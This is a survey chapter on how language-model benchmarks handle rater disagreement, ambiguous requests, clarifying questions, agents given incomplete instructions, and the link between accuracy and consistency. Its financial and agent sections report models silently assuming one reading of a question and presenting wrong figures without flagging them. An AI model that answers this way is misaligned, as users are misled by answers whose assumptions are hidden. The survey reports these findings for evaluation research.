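In SNLI and MultiNLI, the inference datasets described earlier, each test item has five labels, and the majority label is used as the gold label. In other datasets, people rate items on a scale and researchers average the ratings. Both methods assume that one true answer exists and that differences between raters are errors. Benchmark makers can also discard items that have no clear majority, or add enough detail to a question that only one answer fits. Yadav's group note that most financial benchmarks fully specify their questions.

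Automatic scoring encourages models to guess what an ambiguous request means rather than ask. A program that compares each response with one gold label gives a clarifying question no credit, because the question doesn't match the label. If a model has a 30% chance of guessing the user's meaning correctly, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and asking earns nothing. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) credits Kalai and colleagues with the argument that accuracy-only tests encourage models to guess.

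People who grade answers can make the same mistake. In Sadi's study, two raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both graded, but they had marked most clarifying questions as wrong answers. Their instructions put such replies in a separate category. The researchers noticed this before the final analysis and relabelled 238 replies to incomplete questions, nearly every request for clarification in the study. Under the original labels, up to 68% of the replies to incomplete questions would have counted as wrong, compared with 34.5% after the correction.

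### Disagreement that more raters don't remove

If raters differ only through carelessness, their judgements should cluster around one value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this with 500 sentence pairs from five inference datasets. They asked 50 people per pair to rate on a slider how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each.

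For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten judgements aside and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten judgements. For most pairs, the two did about equally well, so a single value was an adequate summary. Where they differed, the model with several curves nearly always did better, because the extra clusters reappeared in new people's judgements, as random errors would not. Disagreement also persisted when the researchers varied how much context people saw.

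Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI items and 1,599 MultiNLI items on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. The new majority label differed from the gold label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI items. These rates don't apply to the datasets as a whole, because the researchers had picked the least certain items. The changed labels make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets.

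Some of those changes mean only that five raters are too few. If 60% of people would choose one label and 40% another, five random raters will give the less popular label a majority 32% of the time. In one of Nie's examples, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and under the old gold label it follows that she is listening to music. Of the 100 new raters, 93 said it doesn't necessarily follow. These raters got about 92% of easy check items right, so carelessness could explain the other seven, but not an even split like the one about the parachute.

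The best models of 2020 were almost always right on items where people agreed, but barely better than guessing where people disagreed. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of item. When people are evenly split on an item, its gold label is close to random, so whether a model matches it is little evidence of the model's ability.

A split vote doesn't always mean several answers are acceptable. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports items that typically had only one correct label, but on which raters disagreed because some had trouble imagining a different situation. Researchers therefore need to find out why people disagree. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that they should look for ambiguity in the sentences themselves.

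### Questions with and without a key detail

The questions in AmbigQA, a dataset that Min and colleagues published in 2020, come from Google searches. Su and Cardie report that over half of them have more than one plausible answer, which gives some idea of how often real questions have several readings. That count doesn't measure how many of the people searching meant the less obvious reading.

Researchers can test how a model handles missing information by writing the same request with and without one key detail. The model should answer the complete version, but when the detail is missing it should ask for it or give the answer for each reading. The pair works like a contrast set, except that the edit changes which type of response is right. If a model gets only the complete version right, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure, because both versions concern the same fact.

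Sadi's group made 142 factual questions underspecified. For example, they replaced Geronimo's name in a question about his tribe, so it read "Of which tribe was this chief?" They tested five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

| Response | Complete question | Detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
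| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |

When the models did answer, their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The five models asked for clarification at similar rates, on between 31.7% and 35.9% of the incomplete questions. In 97 cases, a model got the complete question right and the incomplete one wrong, while the reverse happened in only 20.

Users would have had little warning, since only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or said which person or thing the model had assumed. Wrong answers to incomplete questions contained words like "I think" or "might" about as often as wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% versus 22.3%, a difference that chance could explain).

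The published counts also let us score the questions in pairs. In about 17% of the 710 pairs across the five models, the model answered the complete question correctly and asked for clarification on the incomplete one. The figure rises to 46% if a correct guess on the incomplete question also counts as a pass. Neither rule is right for every pair, because some incomplete questions still pointed strongly to one answer and others didn't. Someone has to decide for each question whether guessing is reasonable, and these decisions can change the score almost threefold.

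The missing detail only partly explains the low scores. Fourteen of the questions referred to a list of options that the models were never given, so even the complete versions were unanswerable. The models were also told to answer accurately and concisely, which may have discouraged them from asking for clarification.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A model might fail to ask for clarification because it doesn't notice the ambiguity, or because it notices and answers anyway. Su and Cardie tested ten mostly older models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. The models answered the questions in one test and judged whether each was ambiguous in another. The table gives some of the results, as percentages of questions.

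| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

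Su and Cardie conclude that the models often recognise ambiguity but don't act on it. The models clearly don't act on it, since none asked for clarification on even 5% of the ambiguous questions. The evidence that they recognise it is weaker. GPT-4.1 called three quarters of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also half the clear ones, and Qwen2.5-14B could hardly tell the two kinds apart. Much of the apparent recognition is a tendency to call a question ambiguous when someone raises the possibility.

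Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most clarifying questions, but it asked them slightly more often when the original question was clear than when it was ambiguous. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made most of them ask even less. The passages helped them find an answer, and finding an answer to one interpretation of the question may have made clarification seem unnecessary.

### Financial questions

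Yadav's group chose Indian mutual funds because the researchers could calculate the correct answer for every reading of a question. The same fund comes in two plans with different fees. Over three years, one fund's Direct plan returned 14.72% a year and its Regular plan 13.97%, so either figure could answer a question about "the return". In the researchers' ranking of acceptable responses, a model should first use what it knows about the investor, if that settles the question. Otherwise, it should say which reading it used and name the alternatives that matter. It should ask for clarification only if it has no basis for an answer, and decline if the data can't provide one.

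In the first experiment, a lookup tool returned a single figure with a vague name. For a question about how much money had flowed into a category of funds, for example, it returned a number called "growth", which was the change in the funds' total value. GPT-4.1 reported this number as the inflow, overstating the true amount by a factor of 2.9. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B together gave 96 wrong answers out of 126 when the tool returned a figure other than the one requested, but only 7 out of 126 when it returned every candidate figure with a clear label. The models asked the user a question in only one of the 162 answers based on vague records.

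Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of two newer models, did no better, with 99 wrong answers out of 126. The other, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave 38 wrong answers and mostly pointed out the problem or asked for clarification. A check that compares the answer with the data would miss these errors, because the number in the answer does appear in the data.

In a second experiment, eleven current models received clearly labelled figures for both plans. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol always pointed out what the user had left open, while five other models produced 140 of the 149 answers that didn't. This result covers only answers that two AI coders interpreted the same way, and those coders were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A third model rechecked these two models' answers and found none that silently chose a reading. The best current models can therefore handle this kind of ambiguity when they are given the alternatives.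 Yadav and colleagues say that their studies show how such failures arise but don't measure how often they occur in practice.

### Agents with incomplete instructions

An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. It can do more damage with a wrong assumption than a chatbot can, because the agent acts on the assumption. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains six incomplete versions of each of 48 agent tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory. In each version, the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The researchers tested five models with four harnesses (the software that supplies a model's context and runs its tools) in 20,160 runs.

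A run succeeded if the agent completed the original task and obeyed all its constraints. Nobody replied when an agent asked a question, so asking usually left the task unfinished. To estimate how agents would have done with replies, the researchers gave each run that contained a question the same system's average result on the complete instructions.

| Instructions | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with replies |
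|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates are generous because they assume that the user would supply everything missing and that the agent would then work as well as if it had known from the start. Even so, none exceeds 37%, because most agents didn't ask. Agents were more likely to ask when the goal was missing than when it was vague, so they would have succeeded more often with missing goals than with ambiguous ones if users had replied.

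The bottom row is harder to interpret, because an agent can't obey a rule that it hasn't been told about and may have no reason to suspect. The 0% is a reasonable warning to people who write instructions, but it doesn't measure the agents' judgement. A fairer test would use only restrictions that a careful person would think to ask about, such as whether the agent may open someone's private files.

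GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth on average with incomplete ones. The ranking with incomplete instructions was the same in the estimates with replies, so the lack of replies doesn't explain the reversal. With the same models, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions on one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% on the other three.

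### Fitting ambiguity into a contrast set

Contrast sets usually leave out ambiguity, as ordinary benchmarks do. A model passes a set only if it matches every gold label, so each item needs one correct answer. A single disputed label can make a model fail a whole set, as the faulty BoolQ label could.

Some of the ambiguity comes from how contrast sets are made. Editors try to place items close to the boundary between two answers, where people are most likely to disagree about which answer is correct. Careful checking removes the disputed items, but it also removes some of the cases the contrast set was meant to explore.

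A test set can give ambiguous requests clear labels by scoring the type of response. The gold label for an incomplete request can be "asks which film" instead of the name of an actor. The question also has to address the right ambiguity. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a test of unclear programming requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than other models, but many of its questions missed the main ambiguity. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a suitable clarifying question, and separately scores how well a model detects the ambiguity, writes a question about it, and uses the reply to answer.

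Such responses are hard to grade automatically. Yadav's group had GPT-6.1 Sol grade answers to vague questions, with access to the data and an explanation of each field. The model passed 42 of the 52 answers that had assumed a reading other than the intended one without saying so. Those answers did fit the question as asked, so a grader needs explicit instructions to require that answers state their reading.

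Test makers can instead accept a set of answers, one for each reading. This avoids marking a reasonable interpretation wrong, but it also gives full credit to a model that picks one without saying so, and it can hide gaps in knowledge. When Su and Cardie accepted an answer that fitted any reading, GPT-4.1 scored 63.5% on the ambiguous questions. They also rewrote each question as a set of specific ones, about four on average, and GPT-4.1 got the whole set right for only 21.4% of the original questions. A model that scored well only on the first measure would serve users poorly when they meant a less common reading.

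For disputed items, researchers can compare a model's probabilities with the spread of human judgements, as Nie and colleagues did. Let $p_i$ be the share of people who choose label $i$, $q_i$ the model's probability for it, and $m_i$ the average of the two. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon distance:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}}.$$

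The distance between the model's label probabilities and the distribution of people's labels is 0 if the two match exactly and 1 if they have no label in common. People split evenly between two labels on the item about the person with the parachute, so a model that is certain the person is falling to safety gets 0.56, and one that gives the two labels equal probability gets 0. On the item about the headphones, where 93 people agreed, a model that is certain of their answer gets 0.19.

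A contrast set could also use this measure. An editor might add that the person has just jumped from a burning plane, which should lead most people to answer "yes", and researchers could check whether the model's probabilities shift the same way. The drawback is that every edit needs many human judgements. Nie's group needed 464,500 labels for fewer than 5,000 items. Matching people's judgements also doesn't settle what a model should tell a user, who usually wants one answer.

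### The cost of asking

A model that questions everything is tiresome to use, and the obvious reading of a request is often the right one. Suppose the most likely reading is correct with probability $p$, a wrong answer does harm $L$, and a question costs the user $c$ in time and patience. Answering costs $(1-p)L$ on average, so asking is worthwhile only if

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary question, the model should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure of the meaning. If a wrong answer is only twice as bad, the model should answer as long as its most likely reading has at least a 50% chance of being right. Answering and stating the assumption is often better than either, because the user can read the assumption in a few seconds and correct it if it's wrong. In the mutual fund example, the model can give both returns.

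Experiments also suggest that clarifying questions help agents only up to a point. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), allowing a moderate number of questions raised the success rate on airline and retail tasks from about 15% to over 21%. Too many questions were counterproductive, perhaps because the extra information distracted the agent. On the programming requests in *ClarifyCodeBench*, nearly all models asked fewer questions than the task required, and reasoning before they replied didn't make them ask more. Current models therefore seem more likely to ask too few questions than too many, at least without special instructions.

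A test should still measure both errors, asking about a clear task and failing to ask about a vague one, just as a test of refusals should include both safe and unsafe requests. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports the share of vague tasks on which a model asks a question, $a$, and the share of clear tasks on which it answers directly, $d$. A simple combined score is $a + d - 1$, which is 0 for a model that always asks, never asks or asks at random, and 1 for a model that asks exactly when it should. The models in Sadi's study score about 0.32. Claude 3.5 Haiku scores just below 0 on Su and Cardie's questions, although it asked more often than any other model they tested.

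These rates count a useless question the same as a good one. *When and What to Ask* therefore also measures how often a model resolves every missing point before it answers, and how often it keeps asking questions once nothing is missing. *LHAW* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, flags questions that repeat earlier ones or ask for information already in the instructions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) penalizes longer exchanges, as well as vague or redundant questions.

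The best balance depends on how much an unnecessary question costs compared with a wrong answer. Yadav and colleagues told gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to check what the data measured against what the user had asked. On vague records, this cut wrong answers from 38 to 9 of 53, but it also made the model ask unnecessary questions in 21 of 53 cases where the data were clearly labelled. The researchers compared the check with doing nothing and with always asking, on 107 answers. If the total cost is the number of wrong answers plus $c$ times the number of unnecessary questions, their published totals imply roughly these figures:

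| Policy | Wrong answers | Unnecessary questions | Cost if $c = 0.25$ | Cost if $c = 0.75$ | Cost if $c = 1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 47 | 0 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Check the data first | 20 | 26 | 26.5 | 39.5 | 52.5 |
| Always ask | 0 | 66 | 16.5 | 49.5 | 82.5 |

Each policy does best in one of the three columns. For an investor about to sell a large holding, a wrong figure would do far more harm than an extra question, so always asking would be the best of the three. Someone casually comparing funds might prefer a model that just answers. The figures also depend on the share of requests that are unclear. Yadav's group chose that share, so it may be quite different in a real product.

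## Whether high accuracy already implies reliability

Most of the tests described so far are designed to find failures, so we should expect them to find some. A reader can accept all of those results and still argue that benchmark accuracy is informative enough. If the models that score highest on a benchmark also do best on new data and reworded questions, a buyer can simply pick the one with the highest score. A good deal of evidence supports this view, including some from studies that at first look like criticisms of benchmarks.

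### Old accuracy predicts new accuracy

When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set, the models' accuracy fell but their ranking hardly changed. They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, where accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. On both benchmarks, a straight line predicted the new accuracy from the old one. In percent, the lines were

$$a_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,a_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \;\;\text{(CIFAR-10)}, \qquad a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2 \;\;\text{(ImageNet)}.$$

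On CIFAR-10, the newest models lost the least accuracy when tested on new images. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older technique fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Researchers had been tuning their models against the same public test images for years. If this had inflated the newest models' scores, those models should have lost the most. Both slopes of new accuracy against old accuracy are greater than 1, so each point gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new ones.

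In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far this pattern extends, using more than 3,000 trained models. A straight line in percentages can't hold everywhere, since the CIFAR-10 line predicts zero accuracy on the new test set for a model that scored 43% on the original. They therefore converted each accuracy with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The table shows how much of the variation in new accuracy a straight line then explained ($R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit).

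| Original data | New data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | Other wildlife cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras | Other wildlife cameras, models without pretraining | 0.536 | 63 |

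Miller's group offer a simple model of why this happens. Picture the two classes as clouds of points around opposite centres. The new data multiply the distance between the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread of each cloud by $\gamma$, and also push the centres in some random direction. When the data have many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction a classifier relies on, so the push hardly matters. The other two changes affect every classifier alike, which gives

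$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}}).$$

If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5% and one with 99% falls to 94.8%. The stronger model still ranks higher, but its error rate is about five times as high as before, while the weaker model's is two and a half times as high.

The argument only works if the direction of the push is independent of the models. If someone who knows the models chooses the direction, the relation can be far from linear. Contrast set writers choose where to move each item, even when they don't look at any model's answers, so we can't assume that contrast sets follow the line. None of the new images in these experiments came from an edit meant to change the correct answer.

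#### Where the relation fails

The clearest exception is Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from breast cancer patients, where models must detect whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. The new images come from a hospital not included in the training data, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models that scored 95% on images from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. Among these models, accuracy at the familiar hospitals was therefore almost useless for predicting accuracy at the new one.

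Small technical differences in how pictures are corrupted can also affect the strength of the relation. Simulated fog on the CIFAR-10 pictures left the relation almost perfect, but one kind of random noise reduced $R^2$ to 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

According to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), noisy data combined with features irrelevant to the task can be enough to make accuracy on old and new data negatively correlated. This can also happen when shortcut features overshadow the ones that matter, the situation critics of benchmarks worry about.

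These results come mostly from image models that, unlike today's language models, learned from a benchmark's own training set. Miller's group also tested image models that had never trained on CIFAR-10. Those models followed a different line, on which accuracy fell less between the old and new pictures. So we can't use the lines from benchmark-trained models to predict how much accuracy a current language model will lose on new questions.

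### Consistency as a result of mastery

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for language models in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They argue that a question that is easy for a model stays easy however it is presented, so a model that has mastered a task will also answer consistently.

They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging in difficulty from IMDb to GPQA, and asked each question in 24 variations. The variations combined two wordings of the prompt, two or four worked examples, three levels of noise (none, odd characters in place of spaces, or random strings at both ends) and two settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

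Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across combinations of model and dataset, and that a model with one more point of accuracy had about one more point of consistency. They conclude that researchers may not need to spend so much effort measuring consistency separately, because it is likely to improve along with accuracy. They also consider very high accuracy on a task a sign that a model is ready to be deployed for it, but add that this applies mostly to older, easier tasks, since models haven't mastered the harder ones.

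### Old failures and current models

Researchers can also underrate models. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) complains that they keep citing the failures of outdated systems as if current ones shared them. His main example is Jia and Liang's 2017 test, which added distracting sentences to passages. The best model they tested scored 81 F1 on ordinary passages and 39 on the main distracting version. By 2019, XLNet scored 89 and 69, halving the error on the distracting passages, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

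Part of the cause is that studying failures takes time. Bowman looked at ten papers on language model analysis from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and half covered only BERT, from 2018. Readers of that literature would have compared the successes of the newest models with the weaknesses of models almost three years older. On one version of the Winograd challenge, for example, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while a newer model that researchers could have analysed in almost the same way scored 96%.

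He also objects to how people use test sets whose writers keep only the questions that a particular model gets wrong. That model scores zero by design, however good it is, and similar models will score badly too, so low scores on such a set don't show how capable a model is in general. The 2020 contrast sets largely avoid this problem because their editors worked without seeing the models' answers. But his complaint about outdated evidence applies fully to them, since a 2020 model's failure on a contrast set is no evidence that a 2026 model would fail.

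Bowman considers hype harmful, but he also worries that exaggerated criticism backfires. A company that sees its system working well will stop listening to researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they warn that the system is biased.

However, his figures don't show that the ordinary score was enough to judge reliability. In 2019, XLNet still scored 20 points lower when a passage contained a distracting sentence. The ordinary test had correctly identified the better model, but it didn't show how often that model would fail on such passages.

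### What stable answers leave open

The 92.4% figure overstates the link between accuracy and consistency, because much of the explained variance comes from differences between datasets. The models averaged 97% on IMDb, for example, and 45% on GPQA. Someone choosing a model usually has one task in mind, and models with similar accuracy on that task can differ widely in consistency. On BoolQ, the accuracy of OpenAI's two open models differed by one point, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%.

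Consistency was also imperfect on the easiest dataset. Accuracy on IMDb was between 95% and 97%, and consistency between 81% and 94%. Two different answers to the same review can't both match the gold label, so between 6% and 19% of reviews got at least one wrong answer, even though the models' error rates were only 3% to 5%. (With 100 reviews, these figures could be several points off.)

Ashury-Tahan's group calculated that chance would have produced a consistency of only 33% to 54% on IMDb. They raised accuracy to the 24th power, which assumes that every review is equally difficult. As with contrast sets, differences in difficulty alone can raise consistency above such a baseline.

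The variations were also mild. The researchers paraphrased the template around each dataset's questions and apparently left the questions unchanged. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, the 2025 paraphrase study, reworded the questions themselves. It covered 34 models and about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each with five paraphrases by GPT-4o mini. On average, the models' answers varied with the wording on 15% to 30% of the questions in a benchmark. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored lower on the paraphrases. Nobody checked the paraphrases by hand, so some of the losses may come from faulty rewording.

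#### Being wrong every time

Both studies count a model as consistent if it keeps giving the same wrong answer. In the paraphrase study, accuracy and consistency rose together among models with more than 15 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (−0.51). The study doesn't fully explain this, but some of the small models may pick the same option every time, whatever the question. Six of them have almost identical accuracy on all six benchmarks, always between 22% and 27%, as we would expect if they did this.

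Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also cite results from a benchmark of questions about tables, which measures how much a model's score on each question varies. In its financial section, a small Llama model had the highest robustness score of 14 models, 0.63, but got only 4% of the answers right. The researchers acknowledge that repeated failure isn't robustness in any useful sense, and say their results look much the same when they count only repeated success.

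#### Stable under paraphrase, blind to the edit

A model that succeeds repeatedly can still fail when a small edit changes the right answer, which is the kind of failure contrast sets test. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days and uses a model to answer customers. One customer writes, "I bought this kettle three weeks ago and it has stopped working. Can I send it back?" The right answer is yes, and is still yes if the customer writes, "My kettle died after three weeks, can I return it?" If "weeks" becomes "months", the right answer is no.

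A model that answers yes to every customer with a broken product would be right on every paraphrase of the first message and wrong on the edited one. If 95% of the messages in the shop's test set come from customers within the time limit, the model would have 95% accuracy and 100% consistency. These scores fit well within the pattern that Ashury-Tahan's group found, and they would suggest that the model had mastered the task. Yet it would fail every contrast set in which an edit moved the purchase across the time limit.

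Testing more paraphrases wouldn't help, because a model that ignores the date will also ignore how it is worded. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say that their conclusions may not extend to changes of meaning, and they tested no closed models. Other evidence suggests that the conclusions don't extend to such changes, at least for some tasks. BERT did worse on edited IMDb reviews than on the originals, and 2026 models still make counting errors on many altered pictures.

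### Equal averages, different reliability

Two models can have the same average accuracy across many wordings and still differ in how far people can depend on them. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measure this difference. Let $A_q$ be the probability that a model answers question $q$ correctly when someone words it in a randomly chosen way that keeps its meaning. If the model gets $k$ different wordings of the question, the probabilities that it succeeds at least once and every time, averaged over all questions, are

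$$\text{Access@}k = \operatorname{mean}_q\!\left[1-(1-A_q)^k\right], \qquad \text{Reliable@}k = \operatorname{mean}_q\!\left[A_q^{\,k}\right].$$

An imaginary Model A answers 80% of the questions correctly however they are phrased, and always gets the rest wrong. An imaginary Model B always answers 60% of the questions correctly, and gets the other 40% right half the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
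|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Access@5 | 80% | 98.8% |
| Reliable@5 | 80% | 61.3% |

On each uncertain question, Model B has a $1/2^5$ chance, or about 3%, of being wrong five times in a row, and the same chance of being right all five times. It would be better for writing short programs that a test suite checks automatically, since a failed attempt does little harm and the system can try again. Model A would be better if the answers went straight to customers, who would ask the same question in different ways and expect the same answer.

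Faghih's group tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks, with reasoning modes off. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the alternative wordings, other models checked whether the meaning was the same, and people agreed with those checks on 97% to 98% of a sample. The table gives the figures for the median model on five of the benchmarks. BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions.

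| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| BFCL | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% |
| MMLU | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |

"Every wording" here means all seven to ten versions of a typical question, so a larger set would lower the second column further. Nobody knows how often real people would use each version. Some of the gap also comes from variation between runs. When the researchers ran four models twice on identical GSM8K questions, between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed. But wording clearly matters too. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's results differed 6.6% of the time between two runs of the same question, compared with 17.2% between two different wordings.

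#### How often the better model changes

Ranking the models by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by the share of questions they got right in every wording. Kendall's $\tau$, which runs from −1 (every pair of models in opposite order) to 1 (every pair in the same order), was between 0.83 and 0.93, so about 91% to 97% of pairs were in the same order.

But people often have to choose between models with similar scores. Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose average accuracy across wordings differed by two points or less. In 62 of these pairs (53%), which model was better depended on whether one success in five was enough or all five were required.

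That figure overstates how common the problem is. For two attempts, Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average accuracy, so two models with exactly the same average must rank in opposite orders on the two measures unless they tie on both, however small the differences. Frequent reversals among near-ties at five attempts aren't surprising either. The models differed by more than two points on both measures in only 11 of the 118 pairs, and in 8 of those both differences were statistically clear.

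In those few pairs, the choice can matter a lot. On BFCL, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same average, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points better on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points worse on Access@5. Accuracy on the original wording can also mislead. In 40 of the 164 model pairs within three points on that measure, the more accurate model had fewer questions that it answered correctly in every wording, although the difference was clear in only 16 pairs.

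Improving a model's accuracy usually raised its reliability too, but not always by a similar amount. On GSM8K, switching on reasoning in six Qwen3 models raised their average accuracy from 89.6% to 92.9% and the share of questions they always got right from 70.5% to 78.3%. On MMLU, switching on reasoning lowered accuracy by 3 points and the share of questions they always got right by 11 points.

### Agents that run the same task repeatedly

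An inconsistent agent can issue a wrong refund or delete a file. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used the 26 tasks from it that other researchers had found free of errors.

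Each agent attempted every task five times in its original form. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made the agents' tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was in its work. If an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$. Five successes or five failures give a consistency of 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

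Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, a score that combines consistency, resistance to changes and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models stated more realistic confidence and broke fewer rules, but they were only modestly consistent. On GAIA, they were no better than older ones at telling which tasks they had completed correctly.

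The two studies are compatible, though they seem to disagree about whether consistency follows from mastery. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but they reply that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, so the argument doesn't help anyone who has to use one now. They also designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, which makes a weaker link between accuracy and consistency likely. They report that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also fail some tasks every time, which the formula counts as consistent.

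The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, each run with one harness. The measure for reworded instructions compares only average accuracy before and after the rewording, so gains on some tasks can hide losses on others. This happened when researchers put meaningless text before questions.

### Three uses of a score

Whether accuracy is informative enough depends on what people use it for. They use benchmark scores to rank models, estimate how often a model will fail, and decide whether it is fit for a particular job.

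There is good evidence that benchmark rankings carry over to new inputs when the models are far apart and the inputs resemble the benchmark. Rankings barely changed on rebuilt image tests, and in the paraphrase study Kendall's $\tau$ was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Rankings are much less dependable when models are within a few points of each other, or when conditions change in a way that affects models differently. Examples of such changes are the new hospital in Camelyon17 and the incomplete instructions in AM-BENCH, where the two agents that did best with complete instructions came last.

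Estimating a failure rate is harder, because near 100% accuracy a small change in accuracy is a large proportional change in errors. The best CIFAR-10 model remained the best on the rebuilt test set, but its error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. When questions are simply reworded, the benchmark can still give a reasonable estimate. In ten comparisons of smaller and larger models on GSM8K, the larger ones averaged 94.6% on the original wording and 92.6% across all wordings. Someone who asked once, in their own words, would be about a third more likely to get a wrong answer than the score implied. But a company could not use these results to estimate failures on kinds of input that the benchmark leaves out, such as the late returns in the kettle example.

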